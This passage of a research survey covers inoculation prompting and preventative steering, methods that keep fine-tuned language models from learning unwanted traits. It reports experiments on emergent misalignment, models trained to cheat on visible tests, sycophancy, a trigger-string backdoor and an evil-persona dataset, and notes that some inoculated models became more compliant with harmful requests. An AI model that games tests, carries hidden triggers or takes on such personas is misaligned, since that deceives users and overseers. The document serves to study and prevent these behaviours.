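The team next changed the context state during training without changing the training sentences. For most sentences, they added a vector that moved the state towards the one produced by a different kind of request, such as a question. They calculated these vectors from other facts and removed them after training.

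| Condition during training | "The capital of X is" (% correct) | "The capital of X:" (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 99.5 | 2.4 |
| Random vector of the same size | 99.7 | 10.0 |
| Vector towards other kinds of request | 99.5 | 94.3 |

None of the vectors came from the request in the last column, so the model had learned to retrieve the facts more generally. Two larger models showed the same pattern. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also improved a good deal with the random vector, from 48.2 to 72.2 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent with the targeted vector.

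In Jang and colleagues' work, the vector made the learned facts available to more requests, whereas preventative steering uses a vector in the same way to keep a trait out of ordinary use. Their result is direct evidence that the activations present during training affect where the learning later shows up. This effect comes from the similarity between prompts, not the size of the error.

There is also some doubt about contextual shadowing, because Park and colleagues tested their models without the news in the prompt. A shadowed model may have learned almost nothing, or some of what it learned may appear only when the news is present. The first seems more likely for the larger models, since they could already answer from the news before training and had little left to learn about doing so.

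### Surprise and unwanted spread

If a model learns little from predictable text, it should learn more from surprising text, including things we don't want it to learn. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, most of them strange or false. In one, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that text, a model also began to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

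The researchers call this priming. They measured it by comparing the probability of the keyword before and after training, averaged over unrelated prompts $X_j$ on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid X_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid X_j)}\right]$$

Of the measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in its original text predicted priming most reliably. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM-2 it appeared after only three presentations of a text. The result isn't simply a difference between rare and common words, because each of the 12 keywords appeared in 110 texts, so texts that shared a keyword could be compared.

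Sun and colleagues also raised the keyword's probability deliberately. They rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2, and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, while the model still learned the original text. In PaLM-2, other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less.

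The size of the first gradient can't explain this result, because the prediction error is nearly the same for a keyword with a probability of 0.1 (an error of 0.9) as for one with a probability of 0.00001 (an error of 0.99999). But training has to move the model further for the less likely keyword. To reach a probability of 0.9, the likelier keyword's score relative to the alternatives must rise by 4.4, and the less likely one's by 13.7.

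In the one-weight model, even a fairly weak aid could therefore give a lot of protection. Suppose an aid raises the probability of a behaviour from 0.00001 to 0.1, and training then raises it to 0.9 with the aid in place. Once developers remove the aid, the probability falls to about 0.0008. Something similar might help explain why requests that never made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training still reduced how much it learned to cheat, although nobody has tested this.

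The evidence for this explanation of priming is mixed. If priming is a side effect of how much the model must change to learn a text, priming and learning should increase together during training. They did in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism. They also found that discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes in PaLM-2 reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent, while the model remembered the text about as well as before.

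## Training prompts that request the unwanted behaviour

A model learns little from training on a fact that is already in its prompt. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to behaviour by requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, so that the model learns less of it. Two groups released papers on the technique together in October 2025. According to their joint announcement, they had discovered late in their research that they were studying the same thing, and they agreed on a name for it.

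Tan and colleagues mainly fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a commercial model, and put their requests in the system prompt, which holds a model's general instructions. They wanted to know how precisely a request could select what the model learned. Wichers and colleagues used smaller, open models and focused more on whether the models would still learn useful skills. They put their requests in the user's message because this harmed those skills less in early tests.

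### Choosing which trait a model learns

The GPT-4.1 model trained on capitalised Spanish with a request for Spanish mostly learned just the capitals. A second model, trained with a request for capitals, answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals. Neither combination appeared in the training data. If a request worked only as a cue on which everything the model learned depended, both traits should have disappeared when the request was removed.

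Tan and colleagues repeated this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. After training with the request for Spanish, the model wrote capitalised English 75 per cent of the time under the test prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." and 35 per cent of the time when the prompt left out "Be concise." After training with the request for capitals, it wrote ordinary Spanish 96 and 100 per cent of the time under the same two prompts. So how well the two traits separated depended on which one was requested in training, and partly on the test prompt.

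In a second dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After training on it, GPT-4.1 answered new questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Adding the equivalent request for French to the French half made it answer in Spanish. This fits the gradient argument, since the request shrinks the errors on the half that contains it and leaves them large on the other. But it's weaker evidence than the first experiment because the request also labels one half of the examples. A model could learn to speak Spanish when the label is present and French when it's absent, regardless of the label's meaning.

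### Misalignment, triggers and owls

Tan and colleagues also tried to prevent emergent misalignment in models trained on three datasets that cause it. One contained insecure code and another contained reward hacking. The third, which they wrote themselves, expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every training example. After training, they removed it and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each.

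For all three training sets, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without the sentence. The same was true of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. But the models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data. Those trained on insecure code, for example, still wrote insecure code when the sentence was absent.

The wording of the request mattered a lot. On the insecure code, a more specific prompt also worked. It told the model that it often wrote code with subtle errors but was otherwise helpful and harmless. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not work. "You are malicious" almost eliminated the misalignment, whereas "You are evil" was much less effective.

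*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained on text chosen to make them expect AI systems to behave well. After ordinary fine-tuning, 6.6 to 7.3 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. A strong request for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and placebo prompts reduced it less. The request worked about equally well with and without the special pretraining, to within 3 percentage points. Some of the protection remained even when the test prompt contained the request, which would be surprising if the models had simply learned to misbehave on request.

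Tan and colleagues next tested a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special string in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the string was present. To prevent this, the team put the same system prompt before all 12,000 examples. A prompt that called the model malicious "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" worked well, even though it didn't identify the token. Calling the model malicious without mentioning a trigger was much less effective. That prompt is wrong about the secure half of the data, which the model can distinguish because those examples lack the string.

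In its last experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on numbers written by a model that preferred owls. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 per cent of the time before training and 25 per cent afterwards. Adding a prompt about loving owls to the training examples prevented the increase, as the theory of subliminal learning suggests. A prompt about *hating* owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not.

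An instruction to hate owls could work without making the model love them, because the training data contain only numbers. If any mention of owls makes those numbers more likely, instructions to love or hate owls could both reduce the prediction errors. The team cites earlier work by Zur and colleagues, who found that an instruction to love owls raises the probability of certain number tokens. In a related experiment, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) compares prompts that come closer and closer to naming the animal a model would otherwise learn to prefer. A prompt about loving animals in general was too vague to prevent the preference, and success depended strongly on how specific the prompt was.

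### Learning a skill without the bad habit

Wichers and colleagues worked with training sets that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together.

| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B (base model) and Mixtral Instruct | Writing Python | Passing only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambience | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" |
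| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" |
| Qwen-2-7B (base model) | Writing persuasive replies | Writing abusive replies | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

In the coding experiment, training with two of the four requests made Qwen-2-7B write more correct programs than before fine-tuning, even though every training answer was a cheat. The team thinks the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. Training with four unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, gave much worse results. With Mixtral, every request gave a slight improvement on the original model.

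In the restaurant training data, every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 out of 4, and every other review scored 0 to 2. The team then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. They tried six requests that named ambience in the training prompts, and the best one recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased training. Requests that named food or shoe size instead did much worse.

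The mathematics data are unusual because no single answer in them is bad. The user's proposed solution is always right, and the model praises the user before working through the problem. But the model also learns to agree with users who are wrong. Most requests that told the model the user was right reduced this agreement. Requests for praise generally did not, although models trained with them praised users less. This would be expected if a request reduces learning only of the behaviour it accounts for.

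For the last experiment, the team selected 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from an internet debating forum. Four of the five requests reduced abuse, and the more strongly worded ones reduced it more. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", did not reduce it.

The team also compared inoculation prompting with a simpler method, which leaves the training prompts unchanged and adds a warning when people use the model, such as an instruction to write a general solution. Inoculation prompting usually did better. On the restaurant reviews, for instance, warnings barely helped.

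### A linear model of the request

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues outline a simple theory of how much protection a request should give. Suppose we can measure a trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_0 = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

$T_0$ is the trait's level in the original model under ordinary prompts, and $T_s$ is its level in the same model when the prompt contains the request $s$. $T^*$ is the level that training rewards, which the theory assumes the model reaches under the training prompt, whatever the request. $T_{\text{after}}$ is the level under ordinary prompts after training. The term in brackets is the amount the model still has to learn while the request is in place, and $k$ is the share of that change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

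Since $k$ is defined as the ratio of these two changes, the equation only makes predictions if $k$ stays about the same from one request to the next. For example, suppose a trait starts at 20 and training raises it to 80:

| Effect of the request on the original model | $T_s$ | $T_{\text{after}}$ if $k=1$ | $T_{\text{after}}$ if $k=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 68 |
| Raises the trait partway | 50 | 50 | 44 |
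| Matches the training data | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Goes beyond the training data | 95 | 5 | 8 |
| Lowers the trait | 10 | 90 | 76 |

The prediction in the fourth row is an overshoot, and the prediction in the last row is that a request with the wrong effect will give a worse result than no request.

If we measure the trait by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of as a percentage, the one-weight model of fine-tuning follows this equation with $k = 1$. When 70 per cent of the examples showed the behaviour, $T_0$ was −3, $T_s$ was 3 and $T^*$ was 0.85, so $w$ fell by 2.15.

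The equation applies to wanted traits too, so an ideal request would raise the unwanted trait to its level in the training data without changing the wanted one.

#### Testing the theory

The team tested the theory on GPT-4.1 mini, using 3,372 everyday instructions, half for training and half for testing. The team first had the model write the training answers, telling it to make them, for example, playful and brief. They then trained it on these answers with a prompt that asked only for brevity, and rated its answers to prompts that asked for neither trait.

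When the training answers were brief and playful, asking for brevity kept the model from becoming much briefer, and it still became almost as playful as it did without the request. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from becoming playful or empathetic. The theory accounts for the difference. Playful answers tend to be warm, so asking for playfulness also elicited some of the empathy, whereas brief answers aren't especially playful.

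A model told only to be brief wrote even briefer answers than those in the training data, which also had to be playful, and training then made the model less brief. In other cases, such as the last row of the table, the request lowered a third trait in the original model, and the trained model ended up with more of that trait.

To estimate $k$, the team measured eight traits in each of four combinations of training data and request. All 32 values were close to 1, and slightly lower where the effects were large. So in this experiment, nearly everything the model learned under the request carried over to ordinary prompts, and the request protected the model by leaving it less to learn. However, the conditions favoured a high $k$, because the model was learning from answers in its own style and the requests were only a few words long. The team expects $k$ to be lower for more elaborate requests,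 so it keeps its requests simple.

#### When the request is unrelated

An unrelated prompt gives another way to estimate $k$, because it leaves $T_s$ equal to $T_0$ and so can protect a model only if $k$ is below 1. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the answers of an evil persona, using prompts unrelated to evil. With random sentences as prompts, the model learned 97 per cent as much evil as it did without a prompt, and with neutral instructions it learned 95 per cent as much. These results put $k$ at roughly 0.97 and 0.95.

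Requests for flattery are harder to explain. On average they left the model with 66 per cent of the evil. Evil scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt, compared with about 92 with no prompt, so at least one request for the wrong trait gave strong protection.

Grant and colleagues also found that training with a fixed request led to less flattery than training with varied requests. The model scored 94.1 for flattery after training on flattering answers without a request, and 41.1 when each example had one of three requests, chosen at random. With a single fixed request, the average score over nine different requests was 5.6. Elicitation strength alone wouldn't explain this difference unless the three requests were weak. Varied wording makes it harder for a model to associate the trait with one particular prompt, so some of the protection from a fixed request probably comes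 from a lower $k$, meaning that the model has learned the trait but shows it mainly when the request is present.

### Does elicitation strength predict protection?

Under the linear model, developers can choose a request without training anything, by trying several on the original model and picking the one that brings out the most of the bad trait and the least of the good one. Wichers and colleagues checked how well this works by comparing each prompt's elicitation strength with the results of training with it. The table gives approximate 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the correlation and the number of prompts.

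| Experiment | Prompts compared | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating code (Mixtral) | 10 | 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.88 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 21 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Abusive replies | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Ambience in reviews | 9 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |

All four correlations are positive, as the theory predicts, but the intervals are wide. The comparisons also include neutral and unrelated prompts, which neither elicit the trait nor protect against it. Including them could produce a high correlation even if elicitation strength did little to predict which of the prompts requesting the trait protects best. A high correlation can also occur when the effect is small. In the experiment with abusive replies, harassment scores for all nine prompts lay between about 0.09 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

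In the mathematics experiment, prompts that didn't raise agreement in the original model gave no protection. Three other prompts raised agreement a lot but still didn't protect well. Elicitation strength was therefore more useful for ruling out bad prompts than for finding good ones.

The request "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. The team cites this as evidence that the method can be brittle.

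These failures may have happened because the team measured elicitation on one kind of question and trained on another. It counted how often a request made the model agree with wrong solutions, but all the solutions in the training data were right. A request can make a model agree with wrong solutions without making the wording of the training answers much more predictable. The gradient depends only on the model's errors in predicting those answers, so elicitation strength is an indirect measure of how much a request reduces those errors.

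### Teaching a model what a name implies

Different requests are hard to compare fairly because they differ in wording as well as in what they elicit. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the words the same and changing what the model had learned about them.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". A third set of examples had an ordinary system prompt and ordinary English answers. They then trained the model on Spanish answers written in capitals, using one of the two names as the system prompt. If a system prompt stops a model from learning a trait by making that trait expected, "You are Bob" should stop it from learning to write in Spanish, and "You are Alice" should stop it from learning to write in capitals.

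The team checked this with ten questions that have one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and measured the probability of "WATER" and "Agua" under a neutral prompt. Bob's name worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. The model came to predict English words in capitals but not Spanish words in lower case. Alice's name had a much weaker effect, though in the right direction. The average log-probability of the lower-case Spanish answers levelled off at around −5, a probability of less than 1 per cent. The team doesn't explain the difference between the names.

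In a second version, Alice spoke German and Bob spoke Spanish. The team then trained the model on German answers and checked which language it used as Bob.

| First stage of training | System prompt with the German answers | Language when the model is "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
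| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| None | "You are Alice." | German |

The last two rows use the same prompt, "You are Alice", and the same German answers. The prompt kept German from spreading only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German.

This is good evidence that a prompt's meaning to the model matters, but the first stage changed two things. It made German predictable for Alice and taught the model that different names go with different languages. The second change would make training as Alice less relevant to Bob, which would lower $k$ rather than the error. The first version of the experiment is less open to this objection. If the names had served only as labels, training as Bob should have held back the capitals as well as the Spanish.

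### Requests with no visible effect

Several requests protected a model without seeming to elicit the unwanted behaviour. For example, requests to cheat protected Qwen-2-7B but didn't seem to make it cheat, presumably because it's a base model and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Putting a worked example of cheating in the prompt was one of the most effective ways to protect that model. The same example worked well for Mixtral, again without making the original model cheat.

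These results contradict the linear model if we measure the trait by counting cheating answers. They don't necessarily contradict the gradient argument, because even a weak aid can protect the one-weight model, and its effect may be too small to show up in samples. Suppose a request raised the probability of cheating from 0.00001 to 0.001. A sample of 200 answers would most likely contain no cheating with or without the request. But the request would lower the loss on a cheating answer by 4.6, and a model trained to cheat 90 per cent of the time with the request would cheat only about 8 per cent of the time without it.

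Wichers and colleagues scored finished programs but did not measure the model's probabilities of generating them, so it is unknown whether this happened in Qwen-2-7B. Grant and colleagues did find lower loss when prompts requested a trait, but their models could already follow instructions.

Another possibility is that Qwen-2-7B learned to obey the requests during training, since the fine-tuning data trained it to follow instructions as well as to write code. It may have started to obey after a few dozen steps, and the request would then have accounted for the cheating in the rest of the data. A test on the original model couldn't detect this change. This explanation can't hold for all base models, though, because a request for flattery gave little protection to the base model that Riché and colleagues tested.

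The original research on emergent misalignment provides a different kind of exception. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned if users in the training examples asked for the code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues regard this as an early case of inoculation. The educational context may have protected the model by making the insecure code itself predictable, so that becoming malicious would have done less to reduce prediction errors. It can't have protected the model by eliciting malice, because mentioning a cybersecurity class doesn't make the original model malicious. The specific prompt about subtle errors in code could also have worked by making the code predictable, even though it included an instruction to be harmless outside of code.

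A small error on the training answers can't be the whole reason the educational context prevents broad misalignment. A context that makes insecure code predictable should mainly keep the model from learning to write insecure code, yet Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the educational context wrote it about as often as models trained without it. The context may also affect what the model infers from the examples, because code written for a class is weak evidence of the writer's character.

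### Requests that don't match the data

Developers often don't know how many of their examples show an unwanted trait, so it would be convenient to add the same request for that trait to all of them. This would train the model to give good answers to some prompts that request bad behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues added requests for the unwanted behaviour to clean versions of their datasets, and the requests did not significantly reduce task performance on any of them. A reader of the joint announcement found this surprising, because training on honest answers to requests to cheat seems to teach the model to disobey. One of the team replied that the result had changed their own view of the method. This team member had first thought that a request to cheat works by making cheating an act of obedience, so that the model doesn't learn to defy its users. If that were right, training on honest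 answers to such requests should do harm. The team member now thinks it more likely that the request makes the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat.

The linear model supports this second view. On clean data, $T_s$ is higher than $T^*$, so training should reduce the trait. With $T_0$ and $T^*$ both at 20, $T_s$ at 80 and $k=1$, the formula gives a final level of −40. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so the linear model evidently fails for mismatches this large, but the predicted direction still makes sense. The clean coding data couldn't show much of a reduction because the models cheated in only a few per cent of cases to begin with.

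Training on clean data with prompts that request the unwanted behaviour can make a model worse at following instructions. After the team trained Qwen-2-7B on polite replies to prompts requesting abusive ones, the model scored lower on a standard test of instruction-following. The coding data had no such effect. One commenter on the announcement explained the drop in terms of gradients. If the prompt asks for something bad and the answer is good, the error is large, and the model can reduce it by behaving well in general, by ignoring bad requests, or by ignoring instructions altogether. If the model learns to ignore the request, the request also stops protecting it against later bad examples.

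The two groups disagree about mixed data. Tan and colleagues concluded from their backdoor experiment that a request has to be consistent with the data, and one of them predicted that inoculation would be much less effective on even slightly mixed datasets. Wichers and colleagues used equal numbers of cheating and honest solutions, with a request to cheat before each one. All three requests they tried on Qwen-2-7B worked, and the model wrote more correct programs than before training. In the discussion, a member of that team called the conflict a good subject for further experiments.

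A difference between the two datasets could explain the conflict. In the backdoor data, a string of characters marks every bad example. A model told that it is malicious predicts bad code too often on examples without the string, and the large errors on those examples can train it to ignore the prompt unless the string is present. In the mixed coding data, nothing in an exercise shows whether its answer will cheat. The model can treat cheating and non-cheating examples differently only by memorising them, so their gradients largely cancel.

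### Longer training and greater obedience

In preliminary results from the experiments with code and abusive replies, the protection faded as training went on, and a model trained with the request became more like one trained without it. Wichers and colleagues mention this as a limitation. Their coding runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps, so the main results give little evidence about longer runs.

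The one-weight model predicts this kind of fading when every example shows the trait. The linear model doesn't, because it assumes that the trained model has already reached $T^*$ and has nothing more to learn. The team suspects instead that training gradually overrides the model's understanding of the request. In that case the errors would grow again, and mixing in general examples of instruction-following might help. Developers could test the two explanations by checking, at intervals during training, whether a copy of the model still follows the request in other contexts. If it does and the protection fades anyway, small errors are the more likely cause.

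Training a model to follow bad instructions could also make it too obedient. After inoculation, two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested were more willing to show the unwanted behaviour on request. Llama 3 relied more on ambience, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated more. Qwen2.5-7B also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to code, although that last result comes from a single training run. The other four models were no more compliant than models trained without the request, and the one trained on abusive replies was less abusive when asked to be mean. Tan and colleagues found a slight increase in harmful answers from GPT-4.1 that could have been due to chance. Both groups think safety training could correct the problem. Tan and colleagues would do it after inoculation, while Wichers and colleagues suggest including examples of refusals in the training data.

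Finally, developers have to know which behaviour they are trying to prevent. In the discussion of the joint announcement, a reader proposed one all-purpose instruction, telling the model to obtain reward by any means, including unintended ones. A member of the Wichers team replied that such general instructions had worked less well than specific ones. This was probably because the models couldn't work out which behaviour the instruction implied, so they didn't show it at the start and learned it during training instead.

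## Steering vectors and measurements of the training signal

In preventative steering, developers change a model's activations directly, so the effect doesn't depend on the model working out what an instruction implies. They can also adjust a steering vector's strength by any amount, which is hard to do with a written instruction. Researchers have used this to measure how the training signal changes as the vector gets stronger, and their results do not fit the simple version of the gradient argument.

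### How to compute a persona vector

Preventative steering comes from *Persona Vectors*, a July 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait. To find the one for evil, Grant and colleagues followed that paper's procedure and had Qwen2.5-7B answer a set of questions under each of two system prompts. One was "You are an evil assistant" with a more detailed instruction added, and the other was "You are a helpful assistant". A second model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The team kept a pair of answers if the one given under the evil prompt scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

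They then averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each answer, and over all the answers of the same kind. The persona vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{evil}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{neutral}}$$

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so most of what they have in common cancels out.

During fine-tuning, developers add a multiple of this vector to the activations $h$ at every token $t$:

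$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \epsilon\, v_\ell$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the steering intensity. Grant and colleagues usually steered at the 20th of the model's 28 layers and trained a LoRA adapter.

### The first results

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), by Chen and Arditi, recaps the original finding that preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits in models trained on data that would normally produce them. The method also largely preserved the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* reports that steering a model away from a trait after training also worked, but sometimes made the model worse at other tasks.

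Chen and Arditi then taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. They suspected this would make it hallucinate more, because in stating a new fact, as in inventing one, the model says something it has no grounds to believe. The model answered about 6 per cent of questions on the new facts correctly before fine-tuning and 93 per cent afterwards. Steering the fine-tuned model strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level cut accuracy to 37 per cent. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount but left accuracy at 79 per cent, so it blocked only some of the wanted learning.

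A second experiment used preventative steering on harmless data, including answers the model had written itself. Steering toward flattery or hallucination reduced that trait from its original level to about zero. The vector creates errors by making the model predict more flattery than the answers contain. Training corrects for the excess, and the correction remains after the vector is removed, as in the one-weight model when the aid overshoots the data. The drop can't come from the vector reducing existing errors, because a model makes almost no systematic errors on its own answers.

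### Matching a vector with a prompt

A post on Anthropic's alignment blog calls preventative steering a variant of inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues tested whether the two methods work in the same way. Their training data consisted of 4,681 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave when prompted to be evil, filtered to keep the worst. For instance, when asked how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, the model recommended gaslighting and isolating them.

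GPT-4.1-mini scored each trained model on 20 open-ended questions, with ten answers to each. As a check, Llama-3.3-70B rescored 192,000 answers. Its scores did not significantly reverse any of 5,005 significant differences between models, but some models' averages moved by as much as 32 points. The order of the results is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

The team matched the strengths of the vector and the prompt using a harmless trait, writing in capitals, because comparing a strong vector with a weak prompt would mean little. They converted all the evil answers to capitals and trained the model on them. A vector or prompt that blocks only evil should still let the model learn to write in capitals.

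To vary the strength of inoculation prompting, they used sets of one to ten requests and drew one request at random from the set for each training example. Smaller sets protect more. They chose the set of three requests, the smallest that still let the model learn at least half as much capitalisation as it did with no aid. They then chose a steering intensity of 2, which came closest to the same level of capitalisation. The table gives results on a separate set of questions.

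| Aid during training on evil answers in capitals | Evil score | Letters in capitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| Ten requests | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| Three requests | 32.7 | 50.1 |
| One request | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Vector at intensity 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| Vector at intensity 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| Vector at intensity 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

On the original data, without the capitals, the average evil score was 91.7 with no aid, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with three requests. These averages combine harmless and malicious answers, and about a third of each protected model's answers still scored 50 or more.

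Both aids blocked the capitals almost completely when they were strong enough to eliminate the evil. This counts against the gradient argument, because a request for evil shouldn't make capitals easier to predict. A single request for capitals that didn't mention evil also cut the evil score to 18 per cent of its unprotected level.

Some of this depends on the training recipe. Grant and colleagues calculated the loss on both the prompt and the answer, whereas Tan and colleagues calculated it on the answer alone. When Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with capitalised Spanish, a request for Spanish preserved 35 per cent of the capitalisation under their recipe. This rose to 92 per cent when they calculated the loss on the answers alone, and to 98 per cent with Tan and colleagues' full recipe. The full recipe helped less on the evil data, where a single request for evil still blocked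 most of the capitals.

Neutral instructions and random facts in the training prompt did not protect the model under any recipe. Models trained with them still learned at least 92 per cent as much evil as they would have with no aid. An arbitrary prompt is therefore not enough, even though a request can have effects well beyond what it asks for.

### The direction of the training signal

Grant and colleagues next measured whether the training data pushed the model towards or away from the evil direction. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at layer 20. The negative of this gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would lower the loss fastest. They compared it with the persona vector using cosine similarity:

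$$C_t = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},\; v_\ell\right)$$

A positive value means that training pushes the activations towards evil, and a negative value away from it. The table shows the average over tokens before any fine-tuning, along with the average loss on the training answers in nats per token.

| Aid in place | Average cosine with the evil vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|
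| None | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 |
| Three requests for evil | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Evil vector at intensity 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 |

The requests for evil reduced the push towards evil to nearly nothing, and the steering vector reversed it. All these cosines are small, partly because a gradient has thousands of components, most of which concern other features of the text. But a small, consistent component can have a large effect, as it did when a network learned to recognise digits by training on images of noise.

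Steering with a random vector of the same size made training push against that random direction, but had little effect on the push towards evil. Random vectors also did little to prevent models from learning the trained behaviour. In another model, Qwen3-4B, training on answers in pirate dialect led to a pirate score of 95.2 without steering, 89.2 with a random vector and 2.5 with the vector for pirate speech.

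Training changes a model's activations only indirectly, through its weights, so the gradient with respect to the activations might have been misleading. To check, the team took one step of plain gradient descent on each of 100 evil answers, then measured how the activations had changed with no aid present. Compared with a step taken without an aid, steering during the step turned the change at layer 20 away from the evil direction for all 100 answers, and the requests did so for 93.

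The signal also changed during training. With the vector in place, the cosine moved closer to zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040. Without the vector, it rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. If someone trained the finished model on the same data without the vector, the first steps would therefore point more directly towards evil than they did for the original model. This counts against the comparison with a vaccine. Steering reduced what the model learned during that training run, but there is no sign that it made the model resistant to the same data later.

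### Better protection at a higher loss

The requests for evil lowered the loss, as expected from the gradient argument. The evil vector raised the loss by about 7 per cent, but gave about as much protection as the requests did.

Grant and colleagues varied the vector's intensity. The loss was lowest at 0.75 and stayed below its unprotected level up to an intensity of about 1. Beyond that, the vector made the training answers harder to predict than they were without it, but protection kept improving. The evil score after training was 63.3 at intensity 1, 33.3 at intensity 2 and 2.8 at intensity 9.

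The reason is that the loss and the cosine are measurements of the same errors. Increasing $\epsilon$ slightly moves the activations at every token a little further along $v$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},\, v_\ell \right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the total loss over all tokens. If a slightly stronger vector would lower the loss, so would moving the activations in the vector's direction, and training pushes them that way. At the intensity where the loss is lowest, the combined push along the vector is zero. Past this point, a stronger vector would raise the loss, so the gradient reverses and training pushes the activations the other way. The vector is then adding more evil than the data contain, and training removes the excess.

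The equation describes the combined push over all tokens, with each token weighted by the size of its gradient, whereas the average cosine counts every token equally. In practice the two nearly agree. The team plotted the loss against steering intensity for 44 combinations of vector, dataset and prompt. The combined push changed sign within 0.06 of the intensity with the lowest loss, and the average cosine changed sign within 0.41 of it.

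A large error can therefore protect a model if correcting it moves the model away from the trait. A large error in an irrelevant direction doesn't help, as with the random vector, which raised the loss to 3.938, almost as much as the evil vector did.

The amount by which a prompt lowers the loss also predicts its protection poorly. In Qwen2.5-14B, ten requests chosen at random lowered the loss by 0.629 and left an evil score of 64.1 after training, while a single fixed request lowered it by 0.678 and left a score of 0.9. In Qwen3-4B, steering at intensity 2 lowered the loss slightly more than a request did (0.112 compared with 0.083), but the evil score after training was 42.2 with steering and 2.2 with the request.

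Despite these results, the claim could still hold for just the tokens that express the trait. The three requests lowered the average loss in Qwen2.5-7B by only 9 per cent, but they may have made a few of those tokens much easier to predict. An average over whole answers can't show whether they did.

### Changing the gradient by hand

A reversed gradient could accompany protection without causing it. To test this, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient during training, at every layer and every token. If $g$ is the negative gradient, $v$ is the evil vector scaled to length 1, and $s = g\cdot v$, they replaced $g$ with one of the following:

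$$g - s v \;\;(\text{removed}), \qquad g - s v - |s|v \;\;(\text{forced away}), \qquad g - s v + |s|v \;\;(\text{forced towards})$$

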